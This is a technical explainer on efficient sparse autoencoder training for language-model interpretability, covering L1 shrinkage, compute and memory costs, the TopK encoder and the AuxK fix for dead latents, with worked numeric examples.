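# Sparse autoencoder designs chosen for efficient training: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, sparse kernels and sharding

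## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what a training step costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In an open model of about 8 billion parameters, this vector typically has d = 4,096 entries. Single entries seldom correspond to anything a person would recognize. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that concepts correspond to directions in the activation space, and that the space can hold far more of these directions than it has dimensions because they may overlap slightly. An SAE is meant to recover those directions, and the list it learns is called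 its dictionary.

Researchers want such dictionaries because a short list of active, nameable directions is much easier to interpret than thousands of raw numbers. They can also add or remove a single direction and see what changes. For example, when a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) traced the fault to one strongly active direction associated with Chinese, and suppressing that direction stopped the mixing.

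### The encoder, the decoder and two measures of quality

Write x for one activation and n for the dictionary width, the total number of directions. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, the basic SAE is two lines:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset, the pre-bias b_pre, from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc with n rows of length d. Each row is a direction, and its dot product with the centered activation, plus a bias, is one pre-activation. ReLU then replaces every negative pre-activation with zero, which gives z. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each entry of z by the matching column of W_dec, sums the scaled columns and adds b_pre back to get x̂, the reconstruction of x.

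A latent is one entry of z, together with its encoder and decoder directions. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the report on Google DeepMind's open dictionaries, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer this term to "feature", which they keep for the concepts that the language model itself supposedly represents. The distinction matters because training does not guarantee that a latent matches a concept. Researchers have to check, and some latents do match one closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined a dictionary trained at Anthropic and found a latent whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

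Sparsity trades off against reconstruction accuracy. L0 measures sparsity as the number of latents that are nonzero on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. The reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². Most papers divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and one minus that ratio is the explained variance. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on average per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

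The older way to get sparsity is to add an L1 penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values and λ is a weight that has to be tuned. The penalty also shrinks active latents below their proper size. The newer designs mostly change the rule for which latents stay nonzero. They keep the two large matrices, so a training step with dense matrix operations takes nearly the same compute for all of them.

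### Why the dictionaries are wide

If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a dictionary with d entries is too small, but nobody knows by how much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, points out that the researcher chooses the dictionary's width, which is separate from the unknown number of features in the model.

Wider dictionaries reconstruct measurably better. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of four widths on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. At their largest training budget, the best explained variance rose from 65.3% at about 16,000 latents to 72.0% at about 128,000. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues found this by training SAEs with a fixed 32 active latents on a series of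 models from the GPT-4 family. The error also fell more slowly with width for the bigger models.

Even the largest dictionaries are incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Templeton's team that there are probably orders of magnitude more features still to be found beyond those in the team's largest SAE, which had 34 million latents.

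A wider dictionary isn't necessarily better. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide one could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent by having a direction for everything, but it would explain nothing. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 released SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They found that the rate at which error falls with width varies from layer to layer with the geometry of the activations. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba found that, when trained on attention outputs, dictionaries of 65,000 latents recovered model performance less steadily than dictionaries of 16,000. They suspect that the wider dictionaries split stable features into fragments.

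Still, training compute tends to grow, and it multiplies with the number of locations studied, because each SAE covers one location in one model. He et al. trained SAEs at three locations in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, so a single choice of width and sparsity requires 84 dictionaries. They describe the training as computationally expensive.

### Six large multiplications

Our example training step uses activations of length d = 4,096, a dictionary of n = 2^20 (1,048,576) latents, k = 64 active latents per token and a batch of B = 8,192 tokens per weight update. These values are realistic. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B both have activations of this length. The dictionary is as wide as the one in Anthropic's smallest run and the widest in Gemma Scope 2, though it is 16 times the size of the 64K-latent dictionaries that the Qwen Team chose for Qwen3-8B.

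The encoder computes each pre-activation by multiplying d = 4,096 pairs of numbers and adding the products, which takes about 2d floating-point operations (FLOPs). Doing this for n = 2^20 latents on each of B = 2^13 tokens takes about 2Bnd = 2 × 2^13 × 2^20 × 2^12 = 2^46 FLOPs, or about 70 trillion.

That is one multiplication of two large matrices, and a training step contains six of the same size. The forward pass uses two to compute the reconstruction. The backward pass uses the other four to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight.

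| Computation | What it multiplies | Result | Dense cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | centered activations by encoder weights | B × n pre-activations | 2Bnd = 2^46 |
| Decoder forward | latents by decoder weights | B × d reconstructions | 2Bnd = 2^46 |
| Decoder gradient | reconstruction errors by latents | d × n weight gradients | 2Bnd = 2^46 |
| Latent gradient | reconstruction errors by decoder weights | B × n latent gradients | 2Bnd = 2^46 |
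| Encoder gradient | pre-activation gradients by centered activations | n × d weight gradients | 2Bnd = 2^46 |
| Pre-bias gradient | pre-activation gradients by encoder weights | B × d, summed to d numbers | 2Bnd = 2^46 |

The backward pass starts from the reconstruction error of each token. Multiplying the errors by the latents gives the gradient of the decoder weights, and multiplying them by the decoder weights gives the gradient of the latents. The activation function sets this latent gradient to zero wherever the latent was zero, which gives the gradient of the pre-activations. One more matrix product then gives the gradient of the encoder weights. The pre-bias needs another, because the encoder subtracts it from the input before multiplying by the encoder weights.

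Together the six products take 12Bnd operations, or about 420 trillion per step. This matches a common rule of thumb, which Mudide and colleagues apply to SAEs, that a training step takes six operations per weight per token, since an SAE has 2nd weights. Careful code needs slightly fewer operations. The pre-bias is the same vector for every token, so a program can sum the pre-activation gradients over the batch first and then multiply by the encoder weights once, as Gao and colleagues do. In the example, this cuts the sixth product from 70 trillion operations to about 17 billion without exploiting sparsity, and leaves five full-sized products.

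Nearly all of the remaining arithmetic is wasted. With 64 of 1,048,576 latents active, only one entry of z in 16,384 is nonzero, but a dense multiplication does as much arithmetic for each zero as for each nonzero entry. Sparse kernels can skip the zeros everywhere except in the encoder's forward product, which is needed to determine which latents are active.

### What has to fit in memory

The example's hidden layer has one number for each token and latent, so it has B × n = 2^33 entries. In a 16-bit format each entry takes two bytes, so the layer takes 16 GiB (a GiB is 2^30 bytes). A straightforward program that never reuses memory could hold four arrays of this size at once (the pre-activations, the latents and the gradients of both), for a total of 64 GiB.

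Only B × k = 524,288 of the layer's entries are nonzero. Storing each one takes two bytes for its value and four for the index that identifies its latent. The total is about 3 MB, over 5,000 times less than the full array.

The two weight matrices hold 2nd = 2^33 numbers, about 8.6 billion, so this dictionary for a single layer has more parameters than many of the language models to which researchers apply SAEs. Training also needs a gradient for each weight, and Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of that gradient and of its square. At four 32-bit numbers per weight, or 16 bytes, the total is 128 GiB. Published runs use similar formats. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes SAEs with 65,536 latents on activations of the same length, with the cached activations in 16 bits and the weights and optimizer averages in 32. With that many latents, the weights, gradients and averages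 take only 8 GiB.

The memory for the weights and their optimizer state grows with n and does not depend on the batch size B, while the memory for the hidden layer grows with B × n. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments, because large batches are easier to spread over many processors. At that batch size, a dense hidden layer for the example dictionary would take 256 GiB. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory cannot hold even the weights and optimizer state, so a dictionary this wide often has to span several devices.

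### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

An accelerator is a processor built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Its memory capacity determines whether a computation fits. The computation's duration depends on how many operations per second the arithmetic units can perform and on the memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second that can move between those units and the main memory. Since the chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, whichever takes longer roughly sets the duration.

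A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator. It typically loads its inputs from memory, does arithmetic on them and writes the result back. Hardware makers have spent years tuning the standard kernel for matrix multiplication, which is fast partly because it uses each number many times after loading it once.

Suppose an accelerator performs 10^15 operations and moves 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, round figures in the range of a data-center GPU. It can do about 330 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so a kernel that does fewer per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time. The encoder's forward product does about 2,700 operations per byte. It performs 2^46 operations and moves about 24 GiB, mostly the encoder weights in 16-bit form and the finished pre-activations. The arithmetic takes 70 milliseconds and the data movement 9, so faster memory would hardly help.

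Applying ReLU to the result, by contrast, is limited by memory traffic. The arithmetic is one comparison per entry and takes well under a millisecond in total, but a separate ReLU kernel has to read 16 GiB and write 16 GiB, which takes about 11 milliseconds. A fused kernel avoids this extra pass by computing each pre-activation and applying ReLU before writing the result to memory. Gao and colleagues report writing many fused kernels for this reason.

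The optimizer's update is a larger overhead of the same kind, and FLOP counts don't include it. For every weight, Adam reads four numbers and writes back three, 28 bytes in all. For 2^33 weights, that means moving 240 billion bytes, which takes 80 milliseconds, slightly longer than one of the big matrix products. The update takes the same time whether the batch has 4,096 tokens or 131,072, so it takes more time per token when batches are small.

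These distinctions determine how much an efficient design can gain. A method that removes 99% of the multiplications does not run a hundred times faster if the remaining work consists of fetching numbers scattered across memory.

### From one step to a whole run

On the same hypothetical accelerator, the six dense products in a training step take about 0.42 seconds. A run of 10 billion tokens has 1.2 million steps, so it would take about six days to train a single SAE at one layer and one sparsity setting. This estimate leaves out the optimizer and assumes that the chip always runs at its top speed, which real chips do not.

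The bill rises faster than the width, because a wider dictionary costs more per token and also needs more tokens. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths until the error stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens this took grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. The cost per token is 12nd, proportional to n. With d fixed, the compute needed to reach convergence therefore grows as

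n × n^0.6 = n^1.6

or n^1.65 with the GPT-4 exponent. Doubling the width roughly triples the cost. Going from 65,536 latents to the 2^20 of the example, a factor of 16, multiplies it by 84 to 97. Part of the reason may be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update: in the same experiments, the largest rate at which training still converged shrank as 1/√n, so wider dictionaries had to learn in smaller steps.

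The exponents are rough. Each comes from one layer of one model, and the GPT-4 fits are especially noisy because the team tried only a coarse grid of learning rates. Gao and colleagues argue that the trend cannot continue forever. On each token, only the active latents receive a gradient from the reconstruction error. If k stays fixed and the number of tokens grows as n^0.6, the average latent gets a number of updates proportional to n^0.6/n = n^−0.4, which falls toward zero as the dictionary widens. Beyond some width, the token count has to grow nearly in proportion to n, so compute grows nearly as n^2.

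Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between more latents and more training steps. Over the range they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as compute increased, so training length again rose less than proportionally with width. They add that this may change at larger budgets. In practice, the budget often runs out before the SAE converges. OpenAI trained its 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens and did not have the compute to continue until the error leveled off.

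Training also takes compute to run the language model, which produces the activations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations per token, or half that if the run stops at a middle layer. Training the example SAE densely takes 52 billion operations per token, but with 65,536 latents it would take only 3 billion. The SAE therefore uses more compute than the language model only when its dictionary is wide.

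Researchers can save activations to disk and reuse them to train many SAEs, but the files are large. One activation of length 4,096 takes 8 KiB in 16 bits, and Koriagin and colleagues put the storage for 1.28 billion of them at 9.54 TiB. They tested how few stored activations an SAE needs by training repeatedly on smaller sets. Explained variance rose quickly as the set grew and then leveled off, and a set 8 to 64 times smaller than the full training budget came within half a percentage point of the best result. The required size grew roughly in proportion to the SAE's width, from 20–40 million activations for 16,000 latents to 160–320 million for 128,000. These results come from single runs without error bars, and the widest SAE tested was an eighth of the example's width. If the proportion held up to 2^20 latents, the stored set would again reach 10 to 20 TiB.

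Reusing activations in this way saves disk space at any width, but it saves much compute only when the SAE is narrow. Training again on a stored activation avoids only the language model's forward pass. With 65,536 latents and a middle layer, that could cut total compute by up to a factor of 3.5. With 2^20 latents and dense multiplications, it could save at most about 13%, because the SAE's own six products make up nearly all of the compute.

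## The L1 penalty: shrinkage, tuning and unpredictable sparsity

The later designs all respond to the same baseline, the ReLU encoder trained with the L1-penalized loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

L0 would be the more natural quantity to penalize, but it is a count, so a small change to a weight almost never changes it. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which gives the optimizer no direction. The L1 term adds λ to the loss gradient with respect to every active latent, whatever the latent's size, so each training step pushes all active latents down a little. If a latent reduces the reconstruction error enough, the reconstruction term pushes it back up. Otherwise it shrinks until its pre-activation is negative and ReLU outputs exactly zero.

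The drawback of the L1 penalty is that it acts on the size of the latents as well as their number (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., *Jumping Ahead*, Google DeepMind, 2024).

### Why active latents come out too small

Take a single latent whose decoder direction v has length 1, and a centered activation that equals g times v, with g positive. The correct value of the latent is g. If the encoder outputs z instead, the loss is

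(g − z)² + λz

Its derivative with respect to z is −2(g − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = g − λ/2

The best value under this loss is therefore λ/2 below the true value. If g is smaller than λ/2, the best value is zero and the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction.

The shortfall is the same for strong and weak latents, so weak ones lose a larger share. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives λ = 5 as a reasonable default for activations scaled to an average length of √d. If the active latents have orthogonal directions, each is then λ/2 = 2.5 too small, which is 10% of a latent whose true value is 25 and half of one whose true value is 5. With 64 such latents active and d = 4,096, shrinkage alone adds 64 × 2.5² = 400 to the squared error, about a tenth of a typical activation's squared length. The shortfall changes when directions overlap. For example, two active latents whose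 directions have a cosine of 0.5 each fall short by λ/3.

The formula also depends on how the code computes the error. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites a version by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey in which the optimum is g − cd/2, where c is the L1 weight. The factor d appears when the code averages the squared error over the activation's d entries instead of summing it. The same L1 weight can therefore cause very different amounts of shrinkage in two codebases.

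Shrinkage doesn't necessarily increase sparsity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the encoder's task of detecting which latents should be active from its task of estimating how strongly. The L1 penalty is necessary for detection, but its only effect on estimation is to introduce a bias.

ReLU makes it hard to separate deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how active it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present but sometimes slightly positive when the feature is absent. Suppose the values are around 5 with the feature and up to 1 without it. Lowering the encoder bias by 1 removes the false activations, but it also reduces the correct ones from around 5 to around 4. JumpReLU avoids this by giving each latent a threshold separate from its bias.

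### A loophole in the penalty

If nothing limits the length of the decoder directions, training can push the L1 penalty toward zero without making the code any sparser. For example, it can divide a latent's encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiply its decoder direction by 10. The latent is then active on the same tokens at a tenth of its former value, so its contribution to the L1 term falls by 90% while its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same. Larger factors reduce the penalty further. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) noted this ambiguity of scale long before researchers applied SAEs to language models, along with the usual solution, which is to hold every decoder direction at length 1.

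Gao and colleagues do this by rescaling the decoder columns after each weight update. They also remove the part of the gradient that points along each column, because Adam's running averages otherwise interact badly with the rescaling. The extra work takes little time. In the example with 2^20 latents, reading and rewriting the decoder once takes about 11 milliseconds, compared with 420 milliseconds for the six dense products.

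Anthropic's April 2024 update took a different route. It left the lengths of the decoder columns free and changed the penalty to

λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖wᵢ‖

where wᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. Shrinking zᵢ and lengthening wᵢ by the same factor leaves the product alone, so the loophole closes. The team believed this was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a one-layer model. After training, it moves each column's length into the encoder, which yields a decoder with unit-length columns and exactly the same reconstructions.

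Neither fix reduces shrinkage. In the weighted version, zᵢ‖wᵢ‖ replaces z in the derivation and is still λ/2 too small. Anthropic's update lists shrinkage among the things left to improve.

### Finding a λ that gives the desired L0

A researcher using this design chooses λ and learns only after training how many latents are active. In nine runs published by Anthropic, λ was only loosely connected to that number. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and was trained for 200,000 steps on activations from a small transformer. Some used the output of an MLP (the feed-forward block in each layer), and others used the residual stream (the running vector that all the layers add to).

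| Location | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 100 | 39 | 20 |
| MLP, four-layer model | 264 | 70 | 26 |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 82 | 33 | 9 |

Anthropic rescales all activations to make λ comparable across models, yet at λ = 5 the MLP of the four-layer model has over twice as many active latents as the same model's residual stream. Raising λ from 5 to 10 also has uneven effects, roughly halving L0 in the one-layer model but cutting it almost fourfold in the residual stream. Interpolating between these runs on logarithmic scales suggests that an L0 of 50 would require a λ of about 3.9, 6.4 and 3.3 in the three locations, and checking each estimate would take another run.

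Reaching a target L0 therefore takes a sweep of training runs. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried five L1 weights and four learning rates, and each run made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. They still had to interpolate to compare designs at the same L0. For the wide example dictionary, one run of 10 billion tokens takes about six days, so trying five values of λ would take about a month of accelerator time.

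A researcher who wants dictionaries at several levels of sparsity can keep all the ones a sweep produces. But a sweep adds a lot of compute when only one level matters, or when the aim is to compare two designs fairly.

L0 can also change a lot while the loss barely changes. Anthropic describes cases in which training half as many latents for twice as long changed the reconstruction error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This can happen because the L1 norm depends on the total size of the activations, not on how many latents are active. One latent at 10 has the same L1 penalty as a hundred latents at 0.1.

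### Exact zeros without a fixed count

ReLU sets inactive latents to exactly zero, so a sparse kernel could skip their multiplications in a trained L1 dictionary. The backward pass is just as sparse, because the penalty only adds a constant to the gradients of the active latents. The kernel could skip the same products for TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token.

ReLU does not limit how many latents a token can activate, which makes it hard to allocate memory in advance. TopK needs room for exactly B × k values and indices, a number known before training starts. With ReLU, the count varies between tokens, and an average of, say, 300 does not determine the maximum in a batch. A program can reserve room for a generous worst case, or wait for the encoder to finish and then allocate what it needs. It can also discard whatever does not fit, but that changes the function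 the SAE computes. Storage formats for variable counts exist, but they still need an upper limit to allocate memory in advance.

Sparse storage works worst at the start of training, when many latents are active. In Anthropic's recipe, all biases start at zero and the directions are random, so about half of the pre-activations should be positive. The L1 weight also starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a run of 200,000. In the example, half of the dictionary is about 524,000 latents per token. At six bytes per active entry, a batch of 8,192 tokens would take 24 GiB in sparse form, compared with 16 GiB as an ordinary dense array. This sparse format saves memory only when fewer than a third of the latents are active.

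A program could use dense arithmetic at first and switch to sparse kernels once L0 has fallen. That would save much of the time, but the accelerator would still need enough memory for the dense phase.

### How much of the damage better values can repair

Gao and colleagues tested whether correcting the values of the active latents would fix the problem, as it would if shrinkage were the only cause. They ran a trained encoder, recorded which latents were active on each token, and froze both that set and the decoder. Then they searched for the nonnegative values of the active latents that gave the lowest reconstruction error.

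In ReLU models, the values rose on average, as they should if the L1 penalty had been holding them down. In TopK models, which train without an L1 penalty, the changes were smaller and did not consistently raise or lower the values. In both cases, the new values improved the reconstruction and the language model's next-token predictions when the team inserted the reconstructions into it. However, the correction closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest must come from the choice of active latents and the decoder directions, which the test held fixed.

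*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the experiment and finds the same pattern. Refinement raised the L1 model's values by nearly a quarter on average but left the TopK model's mean value unchanged. It also closed 91% of what the paper calls the L1 model's reconstruction gap. The two studies may measure different gaps, so this figure doesn't establish that the repair was much more complete than OpenAI's. The direction of the changes is the firmer evidence for shrinkage.

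The test matters in practice because low-compute repairs work in a similar way. Wright and Sharkey proposed learning one correction factor per latent after the main training. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits* describes a variant that also fine-tunes the decoder on reconstruction error alone, with the encoder weights fixed to preserve sparsity. Such methods can restore the sizes of latents and, in the second case, improve their directions, but they cannot make the encoder detect a feature it misses.

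Another partial remedy is to train a ReLU model with a low L1 weight and discard its weaker activations afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that this sometimes works better than reaching the same sparsity with a high L1 weight. The researcher can then choose L0 at test time without retraining, but training still involves the denser code.

### The 34-million-latent run

Despite these problems, the L1 design reached a very large scale. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, all using ReLU and the penalty weighted by decoder length. They used λ = 5 for all three, accepting whatever L0 resulted instead of sweeping over λ, and searched only a narrow range of learning rates. They had found that dictionaries with a low loss at this setting tended to be interpretable, but they acknowledged that they had no clear way to decide how much reconstruction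 accuracy to give up for sparsity.

Many latents in the larger runs were dead by the end, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team found about 2% dead in the 1-million dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest therefore had only about 12 million live latents, a little over four times as many as the 4-million dictionary, despite being eight times wider. With dense matrix products, a dead latent takes as much computation as a live one, so close to two thirds of the arithmetic at the end of the largest run would have gone to dead latents.

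The L1 penalty does not explain all of the dead latents. Gao and colleagues' L1 baselines had few, about as many as their TopK models or fewer, while TopK models trained without countermeasures had up to 90%. Anthropic's April update reported under 1% dead with no special treatment. The high shares in the later runs suggest a problem of scale that the training recipe had not solved.

The L1 design also has engineering advantages. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that ReLU acts on each pre-activation separately, whereas TopK requires a partial sort. A kernel can therefore apply ReLU as it finishes computing each pre-activation. If the dictionary is split across several accelerators, each can determine which of its own latents are active without the values held on the others. The loss is continuous, and ordinary backpropagation supplies a gradient for every parameter, without the substitute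 gradients that JumpReLU's threshold requires.

Anthropic's team apparently had more trouble with engineering than with the mathematics of SAEs. Strad's *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability* summarizes a discussion in which the researchers described the mathematics as relatively simple and well suited to larger models. They had trouble dividing an SAE's parameters among many GPUs after it outgrew one, and shuffling the training data. As the data grew toward petabytes, shuffling slowed their experiments so much that they redesigned it. Changing the activation function would have solved neither problem, but Anthropic has since adopted JumpReLU, according to *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's documentation for a widely used training library.

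## TopK and BatchTopK: setting the number of active latents

TopK fixes L0 directly by keeping a token's k largest pre-activations and setting the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced the idea in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, using small image datasets, ten years before OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. They argued for it partly on the grounds of speed. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for every input to find the few directions that fit it best, then updates the dictionary with slow steps such as matrix inversions. The k-sparse autoencoder needs only matrix multiplications and a sort, so it can handle problems too large for the classical algorithms.

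Ranking the pre-activations once is a shortcut, because directions that overlap distort them. If the correct code gives latent i the value zᵢ, its pre-activation is zᵢ plus a contribution from every other active latent, in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. Makhzani and Frey proved that the k largest pre-activations still belong to the correct latents if

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, and z₁ and z_k are the largest and smallest active values. Very wide dictionaries can't meet this condition. With k = 64, μ would have to be at most 1/128 even if all the active latents were equally strong. But among 2^20 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least about 1/64, by a standard geometric result called the Welch bound.

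The proof covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps push a pre-activation in the same direction. If the latents' directions are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and 64 equally strong latents typically shift a pre-activation by about an eighth of each latent's strength. Among a million inactive latents, the largest shift would be nearly five times that. Strong latents therefore still rank at the top, but weak ones can be displaced by latents that should be inactive.

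Gao and colleagues at OpenAI kept the decoder of the ReLU design and changed the encoder to

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The training loss is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² alone. Leaving out the optional encoder bias b_enc slowed convergence slightly in the team's tests but did not change the final error. Their code also applies ReLU to prevent negative latents, but this makes no visible difference to training because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

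### A forward and a backward pass with six latents

Suppose a centered activation is x = (5, 1, 3), the dictionary has six latents, and k = 2. Each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, except that latent 1's encoder direction is a fifth too short, so its pre-activation is 4 instead of 5.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Pre-activation | After TopK | Gradient reaching the encoder |
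|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | none |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 | none |
| 6 | (−0.8, −0.6, 0) | −4.6 | 0 | none |

TopK keeps latents 1 and 3, and the decoder returns 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 3). The error x − x̂ is (1, 1, 0), so the loss is 2.

In the backward pass, the gradient of the loss with respect to an active latent is −2 times the dot product of the error with the latent's decoder direction. This is −2 for latent 1, so increasing the latent would reduce the loss, and the update lengthens its encoder direction. The gradient is 0 for latent 3, because its value of 3 is already correct. The gradient for each decoder direction is −2 times the latent's value times the error, which is (−8, −8, 0) for latent 1 and (−6, −6, 0) for latent 3. Gradient descent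 subtracts these, so both directions tilt toward the part of x that the reconstruction missed.

The other four latents receive no gradient, because their outputs are zero and a small change to their weights would leave them at zero. This matters for latent 2, which a ReLU encoder would have kept and which would have removed half of the squared error. Latent 2 can improve only on tokens where it ranks among the top two.

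The L1 penalty was there to stop the SAE from reducing its error by activating more and more latents. TopK makes the penalty unnecessary because it fixes the number of active latents at two, whatever the weights are. Training can then raise latent 1 to 5, whereas an L1 penalty would hold it at 5 − λ/2. The scaling loophole also disappears, because making latents smaller no longer lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues still rescale the decoder directions to length 1 after every step, but only because they found that it lowers the error slightly.

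The fixed count also lets a program allocate its sparse buffers once and use sparse kernels from the first training step, without the dense phase of an L1-trained SAE. Each token has the same number of index-value pairs, so the work is easy to divide evenly among a GPU's processors. Tuning also takes less compute, because reaching a chosen L0 takes one run instead of a sweep over λ.

### OpenAI's comparison with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs

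Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the ReLU baseline and with ProLU and Gated SAEs, two designs that also try to avoid shrinkage. ProLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. A Gated SAE decides which latents are active separately from estimating their sizes. Both still need a sparsity penalty. The team tested three learning rates for each design, with five penalty weights for Gated SAEs and six for ProLU. Each run made six passes over 6.4 billion tokens. They also tried two substitute gradients for ProLU's threshold, one of which never gave more than 25 active latents, however small the penalty.

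With 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU at equal L0, and about as well as Gated. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary width when the team held L0 at 128. The team also inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured how much its next-token predictions worsened. With 131,072 latents, TopK worsened them less than all three alternatives did, even at the same reconstruction error. The GPT-4 runs showed a similar pattern, but the team was less confident in them.

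The tie with Gated SAEs suggests that much of TopK's gain in reconstruction comes from removing shrinkage, which other designs can also do. TopK's clearer advantage over those designs is that it needs no penalty weight.

The team also found signs that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. They automatically described each latent with a set of short token patterns with wildcards, and measured how well the patterns predicted when the latent was active. At similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents and at least 0.9 times the precision. One likely reason is that TopK zeroes out weak activations, which are often the hardest to explain. However, such patterns can capture only simple latents.

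A researcher still has to choose k. For a dictionary of 2^20 latents, OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 predicts that about 36% of the variance goes unexplained at k = 32, 31% at k = 64 and 28% at k = 128. Part of this error depends only on k. At k = 64, about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained even with an infinitely wide dictionary, if the formula held that far. A larger k is not automatically better, since OpenAI also found that token patterns explained latents less well as k rose, while the effects of removing a single latent became more concentrated on a few output tokens. A later section covers how a wrongly chosen k affects the features themselves.

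The largest TopK run produced a 16-million-latent SAE. When its reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, the loss rises to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The SAE still scores 98.2% on an older measure, the share of the loss it recovers relative to replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing an entire layer's activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison, so this measure is a weak test of whether an efficient design has lost accuracy.

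### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

TopK has no penalty that pushes latents toward zero, but it can still leave them dead. A latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training doesn't improve it, while the latents that do rank there keep getting better. Makhzani and Frey saw this on handwritten digits with k = 15. They started training with k = 100 and lowered it gradually to 15 over the first half of the run, so that every latent had a chance to learn before the selection became strict.

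Gao and colleagues instead used an auxiliary loss, called AuxK. Their training code flags a latent as dead when it has not been active for 10 million tokens. On each token, AuxK then takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and uses them to predict what the main reconstruction missed. If e = x − x̂ is the main error and ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of it, the full loss is

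‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. In the six-latent example, suppose latent 2 is dead and AuxK may use one latent. The main error is (1, 1, 0), and latent 2 has a pre-activation of 1, so ê is (0, 1, 0). This leaves (1, 0, 0) unexplained, and the gradient tilts latent 2's decoder direction toward it. On tokens where latent 2 predicts too little of the error, the gradient also raises its encoder output. After enough such updates it may rank among the top k again and rejoin the main reconstruction.

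The team reports that AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute. The increase is small because both losses share the encoder's forward product, which is the most expensive step once sparse kernels handle the others. Without sparse kernels, AuxK would add three full-sized matrix products (the decoder's forward product, the decoder gradient and the latent gradient) to the five in an ordinary step, an increase of about 60%.

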